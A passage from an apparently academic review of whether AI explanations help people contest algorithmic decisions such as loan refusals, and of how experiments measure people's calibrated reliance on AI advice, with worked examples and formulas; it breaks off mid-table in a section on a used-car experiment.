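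## Theory: what an explanation can prove in a challenge

A person who challenges a refusal has to show that it was a mistake. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that the usual types of explanation can't show this on their own, although many researchers expect explanations to help.

Huang and Grote (2026) begin their argument in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* by distinguishing recourse from contestability. Recourse accepts a loan refusal as correct and aims to change both the decision and the applicant's ability to repay. An applicant who contests the refusal maintains that they would have repaid all along. Huang and Grote also describe the difference in terms of time, with recourse aiming for a better future decision and contestability aiming to undo a past one. A recourse success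 rate therefore doesn't measure how many wrong decisions were corrected.

### What counts as a correct decision

Freiesleben and colleagues define three decisions about an applicant $i$, where 1 means approval and 0 means refusal:

- The *normatively correct* decision is $d^*(i) = y^{(i)}$, where $y^{(i)}$ is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. A bank with perfect foresight would make this decision every time.
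- The *epistemically correct* decision is the best one the bank could make from the applicant's features $x$, such as income and loan length. It is $d(x) = 1$ if $p(x) > \tau$ and 0 otherwise, where $p(x)$ is the true probability that someone with those features repays. The threshold $\tau$ reflects how much risk the bank accepts.
- The *actual* decision is $\hat d(\tilde x) = 1$ if $\hat p(\tilde x) > \tau$ and 0 otherwise. Here $\hat p$ is the model's estimate and $\tilde x$ is what the bank has on file, and either can be wrong.

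They then rank the grounds for a challenge from strongest to weakest. Here, $x'$ stands for the features of a similar applicant.

| Level | What is wrong | In symbols | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges what the applicant would do | $\hat d(\tilde x) \neq d^*(i)$ | Neglected facts |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudges what the applicant's features justify | $\hat d(\tilde x) \neq d(x)$ | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
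| Somewhere contestability | The decision would be wrong for a similar applicant | $\hat d(x') \neq d(x')$ | A counterfactual or Anchors explanation that clashes with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The estimated probability is wrong for a similar applicant | $\hat p(x') \neq p(x')$ | A LIME explanation that clashes with a sound intuition |

If the data are correct, epistemic contestability implies somewhere contestability, which implies somewhere inaccuracy. Normative contestability is a separate matter. Suppose the threshold $\tau$ is 0.75 and 100 applicants each have a 60% chance of repaying. The bank refuses them all, which is epistemically correct, even though about 60 would have repaid. An appeals process that perfectly enforced the bank's rule would uphold every refusal.

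### An applicant refused at 1,344 and approved at 1,382

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree, a model that sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, on the German Credit data. They then found the refused applicant whose application needed the smallest change to be approved (the closest counterfactual). The tree refused this person's request for 1,344 but would have approved 1,382 with everything else unchanged.

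If two nearly identical applicants should get the same decision, as most people would say, then one of these two decisions must be wrong, but the counterfactual doesn't show which. The mistake could be the approval at 1,382, in which case the tree was right to refuse the applicant and would be too generous to someone slightly different. Different decisions for similar applicants can also be justified, since a bank has good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old.

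LIME varies the applicant's features slightly, records how the model's estimate changes, and fits a linear formula to the results. For the same applicant, it gave the requested amount a positive weight of 0.0614, so asking for more money improved the estimate. This clashes with the intuition that a larger loan is harder to repay. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the intuition is right and the formula fits closely enough, the model's estimate must be wrong somewhere nearby. This finding is even weaker, because a wrong estimate need not change any decision. If the threshold is 50% and the model estimates 20% where the truth is 35%, the bank should refuse either way.

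*Anchors* looks for a short rule that is enough to determine the model's decision for nearly all similar people. The published example uses a different applicant and a simpler tree. That tree refused all 83 people in the training data who had certain types of checking account and a loan longer than 31.5 months. Suppose people with long loans and good savings should be approved. Ten of the 83 had good savings, so the tree is wrong about people like them. An applicant with a long loan and no savings learns only that the tree makes mistakes about other people.

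An applicant who does have the savings has a stronger case than the paper suggests, because their refusal is wrong if the savings rule has no exceptions. But the case depends entirely on that rule, and a bank is unlikely to accept that good savings always outweigh, say, heavy debts.

The examples don't show how common such oddities are. The first tree classified only 68% of test applicants correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for 70%, and the researchers deliberately chose its most striking case. Even with a better tree, though, proof of a nearby error would be a weak reason to reverse a particular refusal, because almost every model makes errors somewhere.

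### Evidence about the applicant's own case

**Equally good models that disagree.** A bank could usually have trained many other models that predict about as well as the one it chose. If some of them would approve the applicant and others would refuse, at least some are wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if the data are correct, the chance that a randomly chosen model from this set gets the applicant wrong is at least

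$$\min\{\text{share that approve},\ \text{share that refuse}\}.$$

If 40 of 100 such models would approve the request for 1,344, the chance is at least 40%. The bank can dismiss this only if it has good reason to think its own model is better than the rest.

However, the smaller share can never exceed half, so this figure alone can't show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence sufficient to trigger a review from evidence sufficient to overturn a decision, and disagreement seems better suited to triggering a review. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose the same measure, which they call the *conflict ratio*, and recommend human oversight where it is high. In COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, they found that at least one of 500 models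 dissented in about 48% of cases. A single dissenter among 500 shows only that the chance of error is at least 0.2%, so the size of the ratio matters much more than whether any model dissents. The result also depends on which models count as equally good. One of their experiments, on employment data, included models up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) summarizes earlier work showing that models tend to disagree most near the decision boundary, so a very close counterfactual is a reason to check for disagreement. But a bank could remove this disagreement. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) tests an algorithm that adjusts models until their predictions are almost identical. Applicants could then no longer use disagreement as a ground for a challenge, even if the reconciled models were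 still wrong about them.

Disagreement between models also matters less when a person makes the decision. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) randomly varied which of two similarly accurate models supplied the score that admissions officers saw for 19,545 college applications. The models put over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, yet showing officers the more favourable score barely changed an applicant's chance of admission.

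**Wrong data.** Suppose the applicant asked for 1,382 and a clerk typed 1,344. When the bank corrects the entry and reruns the model, the application is approved. The bank would find it hard to resist this challenge without questioning its own model. The applicant needs to see the data the bank has on file and know what the model would decide with the right values. Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would reveal the error only if it included that ratio, so it is simpler to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

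The proof that wrong data can overturn a decision assumes that the model is right about the corrected features. That assumption is doubtful here because the approval at 1,382 may itself be the mistake. Correcting the record ensures that the bank treats the applicant as its model would treat anyone with those features, which is fair in one sense but doesn't guarantee a sound loan.

**Neglected facts.** The model may be right about everything it used and still leave out a fact that would change the decision. If $\tau$ is 0.75 and the applicant's features imply a 70% chance of repaying, the refusal is epistemically correct. But suppose the applicant has just signed a permanent job contract, which the model doesn't use, and people with the same features and such a contract repay 85% of the time. By its own standard, the bank should then approve the loan. In symbols, with $e$ for the new fact,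 $d_X(x) \neq d_{X,E}(x, e)$.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that ideal use of extra evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In general, this holds only when the threshold $\tau$ is 0.5. Suppose a bank with a threshold of 0.75 has 100 applicants who each seem to have an 80% chance of repaying. It approves them all, and 20 default. If new evidence splits them into 50 people at 90% and 50 at 70%, the bank refuses the second group. It now has 5 defaults and 35 wrongful refusals, so errors rise from 20 to 40. However, ideal use of the evidence cannot increase the expected loss when errors are weighted by the bank's own priorities. A threshold of 0.75 treats a default as three times as bad as a wrongful refusal, so the weighted loss falls from 60 to 50.

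In practice, the bank usually has no model of how much a job contract matters, so the applicant has to persuade a person.

### Limits of the argument

All of this holds decision makers only to standards they have already accepted. A bank could set $\tau$ at 0.95 and refuse many people who would repay, and each of those refusals could be epistemically correct. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that people can also object to the standard itself, or to discrimination, but leave those disputes aside.

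That choice makes explanations look less useful than they are. Huang and Grote argue that a rejected job applicant has grounds for a challenge if a counterfactual shows that the model would have selected them for an interview had they been white. The complaint is about how the model treated this person, so it doesn't matter whether its prediction was accurate. The right counterfactual can be hard to get, because the organisation can choose to disclose only ones that don't reveal discrimination. Combinations of characteristics also need checking, since changing both race and sex might alter the decision when changing either alone would not. The number of combinations roughly doubles with each added protected characteristic. Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model, with help from a case worker. They include the limit because unrestricted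 testing could reveal private data or allow someone to copy the model.

Explanations can also help people find neglected facts. In another of their examples, a model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, which tends to cause too much iron. Learning that his diet drove the prediction doesn't prove it wrong, but he can work out which part of his medical history to mention if he knows enough medicine to make the connection.

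Another limitation is that the theory rests on proofs and constructed examples. Freiesleben and colleagues didn't test whether reviewers who receive these kinds of evidence actually reverse decisions, and their account assumes that the organisation wants to correct its mistakes. Little other research fills this gap. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues) notes how little is known about putting contestability into practice in a way that meets the needs of the people affected. Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about the lack of empirical work in *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, and worked with social counselors to design an interface for challenging a welfare fraud detection system.

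### How recourse can increase errors

Recourse can increase the number of wrong decisions, even when the original refusals were mostly right. Suppose a bank approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and refuses 100 people who each have a 10% chance. About 10 of them would have repaid, so those refusals are wrong. The bank then tells all 100 the smallest change that would get them approved, and they make it. Each now has a 50% chance of repaying, so the bank approves them all and about 50 default. Errors have risen from about 10 to about 50, although the advice improved people's finances. If the changes were only cosmetic, about 90 would default.

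Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, prove that following the advice raises the error rate whenever the original model is as accurate as its features allow and the advice takes people only as far as the decision boundary, where the outcome is least certain. In their simulated example, the error rate rises from roughly a tenth to nearly a third. They also found increases in most of their tests on real datasets. On census data, one neural network's error rate rose from 16% to 38%, though a different model's fell from 15% to 5% with one type of advice. Nobody followed the advice in these tests, so the researchers used a second model to estimate what would have happened.

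More errors do not necessarily mean more harm. In the loan example, recourse eliminates 10 wrongful refusals and causes 50 defaults, so it increases harm unless a wrongful refusal is more than five times as bad as a default. Counting errors also leaves out the benefit to the 40 extra people who can now repay a loan.

A bank that expects people to follow its advice can raise its requirements to compensate. Fokkema and colleagues show that the bank would then lend to the same people as if it had given no advice, but some of them would first have to make changes that it had not previously required. Their extra effort achieves nothing if the changes are cosmetic.

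Advice can also stop working once many people follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, describe a company that favours programmers who are very active on the code-sharing site GitHub. If rejected applicants use tools to inflate their activity, a retrained model learns to ignore that activity and rejects them again. In a simulation based on college admissions data, retraining cut the acceptance rate of people who had followed standard counterfactual advice by nearly 80%. Advice that improved their actual qualifications kept working. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, likewise conclude that advice that ignores causes can encourage gaming and make the model less accurate. A recourse success rate should therefore account for what happened after approval, such as repayment.

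### Measuring the evidence in a notice

For contestability, a bank could measure how often its notices give people evidence that would change a wrong decision:

$$\text{evidence rate} = \frac{\text{wrong refusals whose notice contains enough to reverse them}}{\text{wrong refusals examined}}$$

The wrong refusals could come from an audit, or from test applications with deliberate errors in the data. For each one, an assessor who has only the notice and the applicant's own documents tries to find the mistake, and the bank checks whether correcting it reverses the decision. A notice containing only "you would have been approved for 1,382" would rarely pass this test. A notice that lists the recorded data would let the assessor find many data errors but not discrimination, so the bank should report the success rate separately for each type of error.

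Reversing a refusal is a stricter test than finding an error in it, because some refusals have several grounds. If a housing agency refuses a family both for their assets and for owning a home, and only the asset figure is wrong, correcting it does not reverse the refusal. One version of Arunkumar's experiment gave the language model every set of facts that was enough for a refusal on its own, and told it to explain them all. A notice would also have to explain every such set for a family to know whether a challenge could succeed.

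The evidence rate is still a process measure. A bank could score 100% and correct no wrong decisions if applicants don't use the evidence or reviewers disregard it.

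## Experiments: how reliance on AI advice is measured

Most experiments on explanations study people in the loan officer's position, not the applicant's. Researchers give participants a series of cases with known answers, show them advice from an AI that is sometimes wrong, and count how often they follow it. Researchers can turn those counts into a measure of calibrated reliance, which many papers call appropriate reliance, in several ways, and an explanation may appear to help by one measure but not by another.

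### Deciding twice

The standard design, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system, comes from older research on human advisers. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a typical version. Participants read a profile of someone, make a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. They then see the AI's prediction with a written explanation, and must identify the features the AI highlighted to show that they read it. Finally, they make the prediction and rate their confidence again.

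Researchers can instead show the advice together with the case and record a single decision. This is simpler, but it doesn't show what the person would have decided alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that this missing information matters ethically as well as statistically. A doctor who would have found a cancer but missed it because of an AI's advice is in a different position from one who would have missed it anyway, but the recorded decision is the same in both cases.

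Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice changes how they treat it. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that participants may become attached to their first answer, and suspect that this is why people in their experiment followed so little of the correct advice. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) notes that making a first judgement can reduce over-reliance but may increase under-reliance. In *First Impressions* (2026), people agreed more with AI summaries of product reviews when they saw the summary before the reviews, and a summary shown afterwards often didn't change their opinion. A two-step experiment therefore probably understates how often people accept wrong advice in a job where the advice is on the screen from the start.

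### The formulas

*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) defines many measures that researchers can compute from a record of each decision. For case $j$ of $N$, let $y_j$ be the correct answer, $h_{0j}$ the person's first judgement, $a_j$ the AI's advice and $h_{1j}$ the final decision. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

- *Acceptance of wrong advice* is $\Pr(h_1 = a \mid a \neq y)$, the share of wrong recommendations that match the final decision.
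- *Rejection of right advice* is $\Pr(h_1 \neq a \mid a = y)$, the share of right recommendations that the person ends up contradicting.
- *Changes to wrong* is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \mathbb{1}[h_{0j} = y_j,\ h_{1j} \neq y_j]$, the share of all cases in which a right first judgement becomes a wrong decision.
- *Regret* is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \left(O_j - \mathbb{1}[h_{1j} = y_j]\right)$, where $O_j$ is 1 if the person's first judgement or the AI was right. It measures avoidable error, by comparison with someone who always picks the better of the two.
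- The *reliance slope* is the share of right advice that the person follows minus the share of wrong advice that they follow. In terms of the first two measures, it is $1 - \text{rejection of right advice} - \text{acceptance of wrong advice}$. It is 1 for a person who follows all right advice and no wrong advice, and 0 for a person who follows both equally often.

Schemmer and colleagues use only the cases in which either the person or the AI started out right, but not both. Let $CA$ be the number of cases in which the first judgement was wrong and the advice was right, and $IA$ the number in which the first judgement was right and the advice was wrong. Then *relative AI reliance* (RAIR) and *relative self-reliance* (RSR) are

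$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{first judgements corrected after right advice}}{CA}, \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right judgements kept despite wrong advice}}{IA}$$

Both range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. A low RAIR means under-reliance and a low RSR means over-reliance.

### One hundred cases

Suppose someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions with an AI that is right about 80 of them. The person starts out wrong on 30 of those 80 and right on 10 of the 20 that the AI gets wrong, so they would score 60 alone. Because each question has only two possible answers, the person's and the AI's answers differ on exactly those 40 questions. Assume the person never changes an answer that matches the AI's.

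Without explanations, the person corrects 18 of the 30 mistakes and keeps 7 of the 10 right answers. With explanations, the person corrects 24 mistakes and keeps 5 right answers.

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 79% | Better |
| Rejection of right advice | 0.15 (12 of 80) | 0.075 (6 of 80) | Better |
| Regret | 0.15 | 0.11 | Better |
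| RAIR | 0.6 | 0.8 | Better |
| Acceptance of wrong advice | 0.65 (13 of 20) | 0.75 (15 of 20) | Worse |
| Changes to wrong | 0.03 | 0.05 | Worse |
| Reliance slope | 0.20 | 0.175 | Worse |
| RSR | 0.7 | 0.5 | Worse |

A researcher would recommend the explanations if they reported only the first four rows, but advise against them if they reported only the last four.

The person became more willing to switch to the AI's answer, by the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong. When the AI was right and the person wrong, switching rose from 60% to 80%. When the AI was wrong and the person right, it rose from 30% to 50%. The reliance level that Guo and colleagues use rose from 21 in 40 disagreements to 29 in 40. Accuracy improved only because the AI was right in three quarters of the disagreements. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a real experiment in which explanations raised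 the overall rate of appropriate reliance, but cautions against reading this as evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. This is a good reason to report RAIR and RSR separately rather than only their average, which is 0.65 in both columns of the example.

Whether the explanations reduced harm depends on how severe each kind of error is. Missed corrections fell from 12 to 6, but errors caused by the AI's advice rose from 3 to 5. If an error caused by the advice is four times as harmful as a missed correction, total harm rises from $12 + 4 \times 3 = 24$ to $6 + 4 \times 5 = 26$, even though accuracy improved. The explanations reduce harm only if an error caused by the advice is less than three times as harmful as a missed correction.

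There is also the comparison with the AI alone, which scores 80. Schemmer and colleagues say that people have achieved appropriate reliance only if they do better with the AI than either they or the AI would do alone. To beat the AI, the answers people rescue from wrong advice have to outnumber the right advice they waste:

$$\text{RSR} \times IA > (1 - \text{RAIR}) \times CA$$

In the example, the left side is 7 and the right side is 12 without explanations. With explanations they are 5 and 6, so the person still falls one short of the AI. This inequality covers only half of Schemmer and colleagues' definition, though they present it as the whole condition. To beat their own unaided score, people also need $\text{RAIR} \times CA > (1 - \text{RSR}) \times IA$, which holds easily here.

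### What gets counted as the AI's doing

When people saw no explanations, they accepted 13 wrong recommendations. In 10 of these cases they had already made the same mistake themselves, and in the other 3 the advice changed a right answer into a wrong one. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the person's first answer matched the AI's, because nobody can tell whether the person was relying on the AI or on themselves. This is sensible for measuring the effect of advice, but it leaves out much of the harm, since an applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses is harmed even if the officer would have refused them without the AI. The AI's agreement might also stop an officer from taking a second look, and neither RAIR nor RSR would measure that.

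Lee sorts the measures into four families:

- *Outcome* measures describe the quality of the final decisions. They include accuracy, regret, and the gain over the person or the AI alone.
- *Reliance and interaction* measures describe how people used the advice, for example how often they accepted it when it was wrong and how long they took to override it.
- *Safety and harm* measures include near misses, which are high-risk cases where the AI was wrong and the person still decided correctly. They also include how often staff reverse decisions, pass cases upwards, or fail to do so when a rule requires it.
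- *Learning and readiness* measures track whether reliance improves over time and carries over to new tasks or new versions of the model.

Lee lists changes to wrong as a measure of reliance and "AI-harm" as a measure of safety, but the two formulas are identical. Both count decisions that went from right to wrong, without measuring what then happened to a patient or an applicant. The counts can also include errors the AI didn't cause, such as when the AI agreed with a correct first judgement and the person then changed it. Lee describes this classification as a starting point that still needs validation in each field.

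*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) instead treats RAIR and RSR as process measures that explain how people used advice. Its outcome measure is how many cases people still get right when the advice is wrong. Comparing this with their first judgements on the same cases shows how much damage the advice did. The paper applies the method to data from five earlier studies with 1,074 participants. In one, 244 people without special expertise made judgements about art, and in another, 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology judged skin cases.

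| | Art | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing wrong advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Right after seeing it | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| RAIR | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| RSR | 0.67 | 0.85 |

The dermatology participants look better protected against bad advice, but they also followed only a tenth of the good advice that would have corrected their mistakes. In the art study, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. A training course or a new explanation that made everyone distrust the AI would improve results on the wrong-advice cases, but people would no longer benefit from using the AI.

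Differences in starting ability can also look like differences in reliance. In a trip-planning study, the share of correct final decisions after wrong advice ranged from 21% to 72% across six groups, and groups with more complex tasks seemed much more vulnerable to wrong advice. Most of that difference existed before anyone saw the advice. Once Liu adjusted for participants' first judgements, the effect of complexity was no longer statistically significant.

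An RSR averaged over a whole session can also hide changes over time. In a chess study, an AI gave good advice 80% of the time for the first twenty trials, then only 20% of the time, without warning. The share of good final moves fell from 70% to 21% over the next five trials, then recovered to 33% over the last five. The quality of the moves people chose before seeing advice did not drop comparably.

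### Small denominators and other kinds of answer

RAIR and RSR use only part of the data. The art study gave each participant five pieces of wrong advice, and participants were right beforehand about half the time, so a typical person's RSR is based on two or three decisions. With two decisions, it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Someone who was initially wrong on all five has no RSR, and Liu leaves such people out of the average. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) had 206 usable disagreements from 27 people for one of its analyses, or about eight each. Scores based on so few decisions per person can support a comparison between groups, but they are a poor basis for deciding which loan officer needs retraining.

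The formulas also suit yes-or-no questions best. When there are more options, the person and the AI can give different wrong answers, and switching from one wrong answer to another affects neither RAIR nor RSR. Luck can then lower regret, because a right answer reached after both were wrong offsets an avoidable error elsewhere.

Some advice doesn't recommend an answer. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested several kinds of AI adviser, one of which named treatment plans to avoid. When it wrongly warned against a good plan, the share of participants choosing the plans it named fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. The advice clearly influenced them, but a formula that checks whether $h_1$ equals $a$ can't describe that influence.

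For numerical judgements, such as how much to lend, researchers usually calculate the *weight of advice*:

$$\text{WOA} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a loan officer first decides to lend 10,000, sees a recommendation of 14,000 and settles on 12,000. The officer's weight of advice is 0.5, the change in the estimate (2,000) divided by the gap between the first estimate and the advice (4,000). This ratio can become very large when the gap is small, and it is undefined when the gap is zero. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore drops cases where the gap is under five units and limits the ratio to between 0 and 1. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, the average was 0.51. That average measures how far the experts moved towards the AI's advice, but not whether they should have.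 In the loan example, if 10,000 was the right amount to lend, following the advice made the officer's decision worse.

### Why the results can't simply be pooled

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed how researchers measure appropriate reliance. They searched two databases for peer-reviewed experiments published since 2018, and 22 of the 729 results met their criteria. They found three competing views of appropriate reliance. Ten studies took the *traditional* view and assessed only whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. Ten took the *appropriateness* view of Schemmer and colleagues. Two took the *dominance* view and assessed whether the AI's influence helped or hurt.

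The table lists every possible sequence of first judgement, advice and final decision in a yes-or-no task, with its label under each view. The second column gives the number of cases in the example, first without explanations and then with them.

| First judgement, advice, final decision | Cases | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | 10, 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
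| Wrong, wrong, right | 0, 0 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong, right, wrong | 12, 6 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong, right, right | 18, 24 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right, wrong, wrong | 3, 5 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right, wrong, right | 7, 5 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
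| Right, right, wrong | 0, 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right, right, right | 50, 50 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

When a person corrects a mistake by taking good advice, the traditional view classifies this as appropriate reliance, while the dominance view classifies it as beneficial over-reliance. In a yes-or-no task, the traditional view's "appropriate" cases are the ones with a correct final decision, so a study that reports appropriate reliance in this sense is reporting accuracy under a different name. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* criticizes this confusion between how people rely on an AI and how good their decisions are. In *Knowing About Knowing*, one of the 22 studies, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) suggest another standard, relying on the AI when it is more accurate than the person.

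Studies that use the same word may also divide by different things. In the example without explanations, "over-reliance" is 0.65 if it means the share of wrong advice accepted, and 0.30 if it means $1 - \text{RSR}$. The appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis divides changes to wrong by all initial disagreements, which gives 0.075. Dividing by all cases gives 0.03. None of these is a mistake, but averaging them across studies would be. (The same appendix prints the weight of advice upside down, so it is safer to take formulas from the original papers.)

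Suppose every study did report RAIR and RSR. The effect on accuracy would still depend on how often the AI was wrong:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{\Delta\text{RAIR} \times CA + \Delta\text{RSR} \times IA}{N}$$

Researchers often show participants far more errors than the AI really makes, because they would otherwise have too few to analyse. Schemmer and colleagues' model was 86% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, but they chose the 16 reviews in their experiment so that half the advice was wrong. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) did the same with 24 reviews and 302 participants. If the AI in the hundred-case example were right only half the time, and the person was initially wrong on the same proportion of each kind of case as before, $CA$ would be 18.75 and $IA$ would be 25. The same changes in RAIR and RSR would then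 lower accuracy from 60% to 58.75% instead of raising it from 75% to 79%.

A reader can correct for this by putting the real error rate into the formula, but only if people would behave the same way with a more reliable AI, which is doubtful. Participants in both experiments got no feedback on their answers after the practice rounds, so they had little chance to learn how good the AI was. A loan officer who sees the AI get nine cases in ten right for a year may well stop checking its answers.

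Participants and conditions also differ from those in real work. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, mostly recruited online. Seven studies used a simulated AI. Twenty asked participants for a judgement before showing them the advice, and four showed the advice at once; some did both. Working conditions can also affect the measures. Haduong and Smith found that a 30-second limit lowered both RAIR and RSR among participants who saw explanations.

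Raees and Papangelis count 7 studies in which an attempt to improve reliance had a positive effect, 5 with a negative effect and 6 with no clear effect. This tally combines different remedies, tasks and definitions, so it is not evidence that such attempts work slightly more often than they fail. To combine the studies properly, a researcher would need each study's number of cases in each row of the table above, to calculate any of the measures in the same way. Even then, it would make sense to pool only studies with similar tasks and participants.

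### What survives in deployment

An organisation that already uses an AI has far more decisions to study than any experiment does, but it usually knows less about each one. Staff rarely record what they thought before they saw the advice, and the correct answer may become known late or never.

| What the organisation has recorded | What it can calculate |
|---|---|
| Advice and final decision | Override rate; with timestamps, time taken to accept or override |
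| The same, plus the correct answer | Accuracy, acceptance of wrong advice, rejection of right advice, reliance slope |
| The same, plus the first judgement | Changes to wrong, regret, RAIR, RSR |

The measures in the first row are always available but are the least informative. In the hundred-case example, explanations cut overrides from 19 to 11. The organisation couldn't tell from those totals that 2 of the 8 eliminated overrides were good and 6 were bad.

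The measure in the second row is harder to obtain than it appears. A bank can count the times an officer followed advice to approve and the borrower defaulted. It can't turn that count into a rate of accepting wrong advice, because it never sees repayment on refused loans and so doesn't know how often the officer rejected wrong advice to approve. Where correct answers are slow or expensive to get, Lee suggests checking a sample of cases or using stand-ins such as the number of disagreements or escalations. Sampling is better, because disagreements and escalations can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. The sample should be random and include cases in which the officer agreed with the AI, since these contained 10 of the 13 accepted errors in the example.

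In a small random share of cases, the organisation could record first judgements by asking staff to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. The figures would then describe only those cases, in which people may be more independent than usual. Schemmer and colleagues instead suggest using past unaided decisions to build a model that predicts what a person would have decided. *Decoding AI's Nudge* takes this approach. It models how people decide alone and treats the AI's influence as a change to that model. For RAIR and RSR, though, the model has to predict individual decisions well, because knowing that an officer is right 60% of the time doesn't show which wrong recommendations the officer would have resisted.

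Random assignment avoids much of this difficulty. If a bank adds explanations to a random half of its cases, officers would have made about the same number of mistakes unaided in each half. Suppose each half looks like the hundred-case example, and officers accept 13 wrong recommendations in one half and 15 in the other. They would have made 10 of those mistakes in each half anyway, so the difference between the halves is the same 2 extra errors that the fall in RSR shows. The bank can therefore estimate the effect of the explanations without recording officers' first judgements, as long as it can find out the correct answers for a random sample of cases from both halves.

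## Experiments: what explanations did to people's decisions

In most experiments, people decide better once they have seen an AI's answer, and an explanation adds little further improvement. When an explanation does improve decisions, it is usually because people follow the AI more often, whether it is right or wrong. The main exceptions are explanations that let people check the answer themselves.

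### What an explanation adds to the answer

Showing people the AI's answer first and the explanation afterwards directly separates the two effects. In the first experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (April 2026), 27 master's students solved up to 16 visual puzzles by finding the missing panel in a pattern. They answered alone, saw the AI's answer and could change their own, then saw an explanation and could change their answer again. The explanation was a short text by a language model in one half of the session, and in the other half it was a heatmap of the parts of the picture that most affected the AI's answer.

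The explanation raised the students' confidence but not their accuracy. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed when they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61), then rose to 3.81 when they saw the explanation.

There was no sign that explanations helped in the cases where the AI was wrong, a benefit that an unchanged average could have hidden. Among the 206 cases in which a student's first answer differed from the AI's, accuracy stayed at 33.7% when the AI was wrong and fell from 64.8% to 62.0% when it was right. With so few students, a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. The design also made it harder for explanations to have an effect, because students had already settled on an answer twice before they saw an explanation.

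A second experiment, with 100 students, avoided that problem by using separate groups and showing each one everything at once. The AI was right about 60% of the puzzles. Students without AI got 24.6% right. The four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%, and no form of explanation did significantly better than the AI's answer alone. Students who read the language model's reasons followed 84% of its right answers but corrected only 16% of its wrong ones. Students who saw a probability for each option corrected 37.5% of the wrong answers, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). These two groups also got their advice from different AI systems, so the difference may reflect the kinds of mistakes each system made.

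Results for doctors were similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI support raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, and adding explanations made no further significant difference.

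### More agreement, whether or not the AI is right

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) did find a benefit. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had experience buying or assessing used cars. Each person judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. A language model gave advice that was right 75% of the time, measured against the judgement of three car experts.

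Each group had 60 people. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. The others also saw a written explanation, the model's separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, or both.

| What people saw | Right decisions | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
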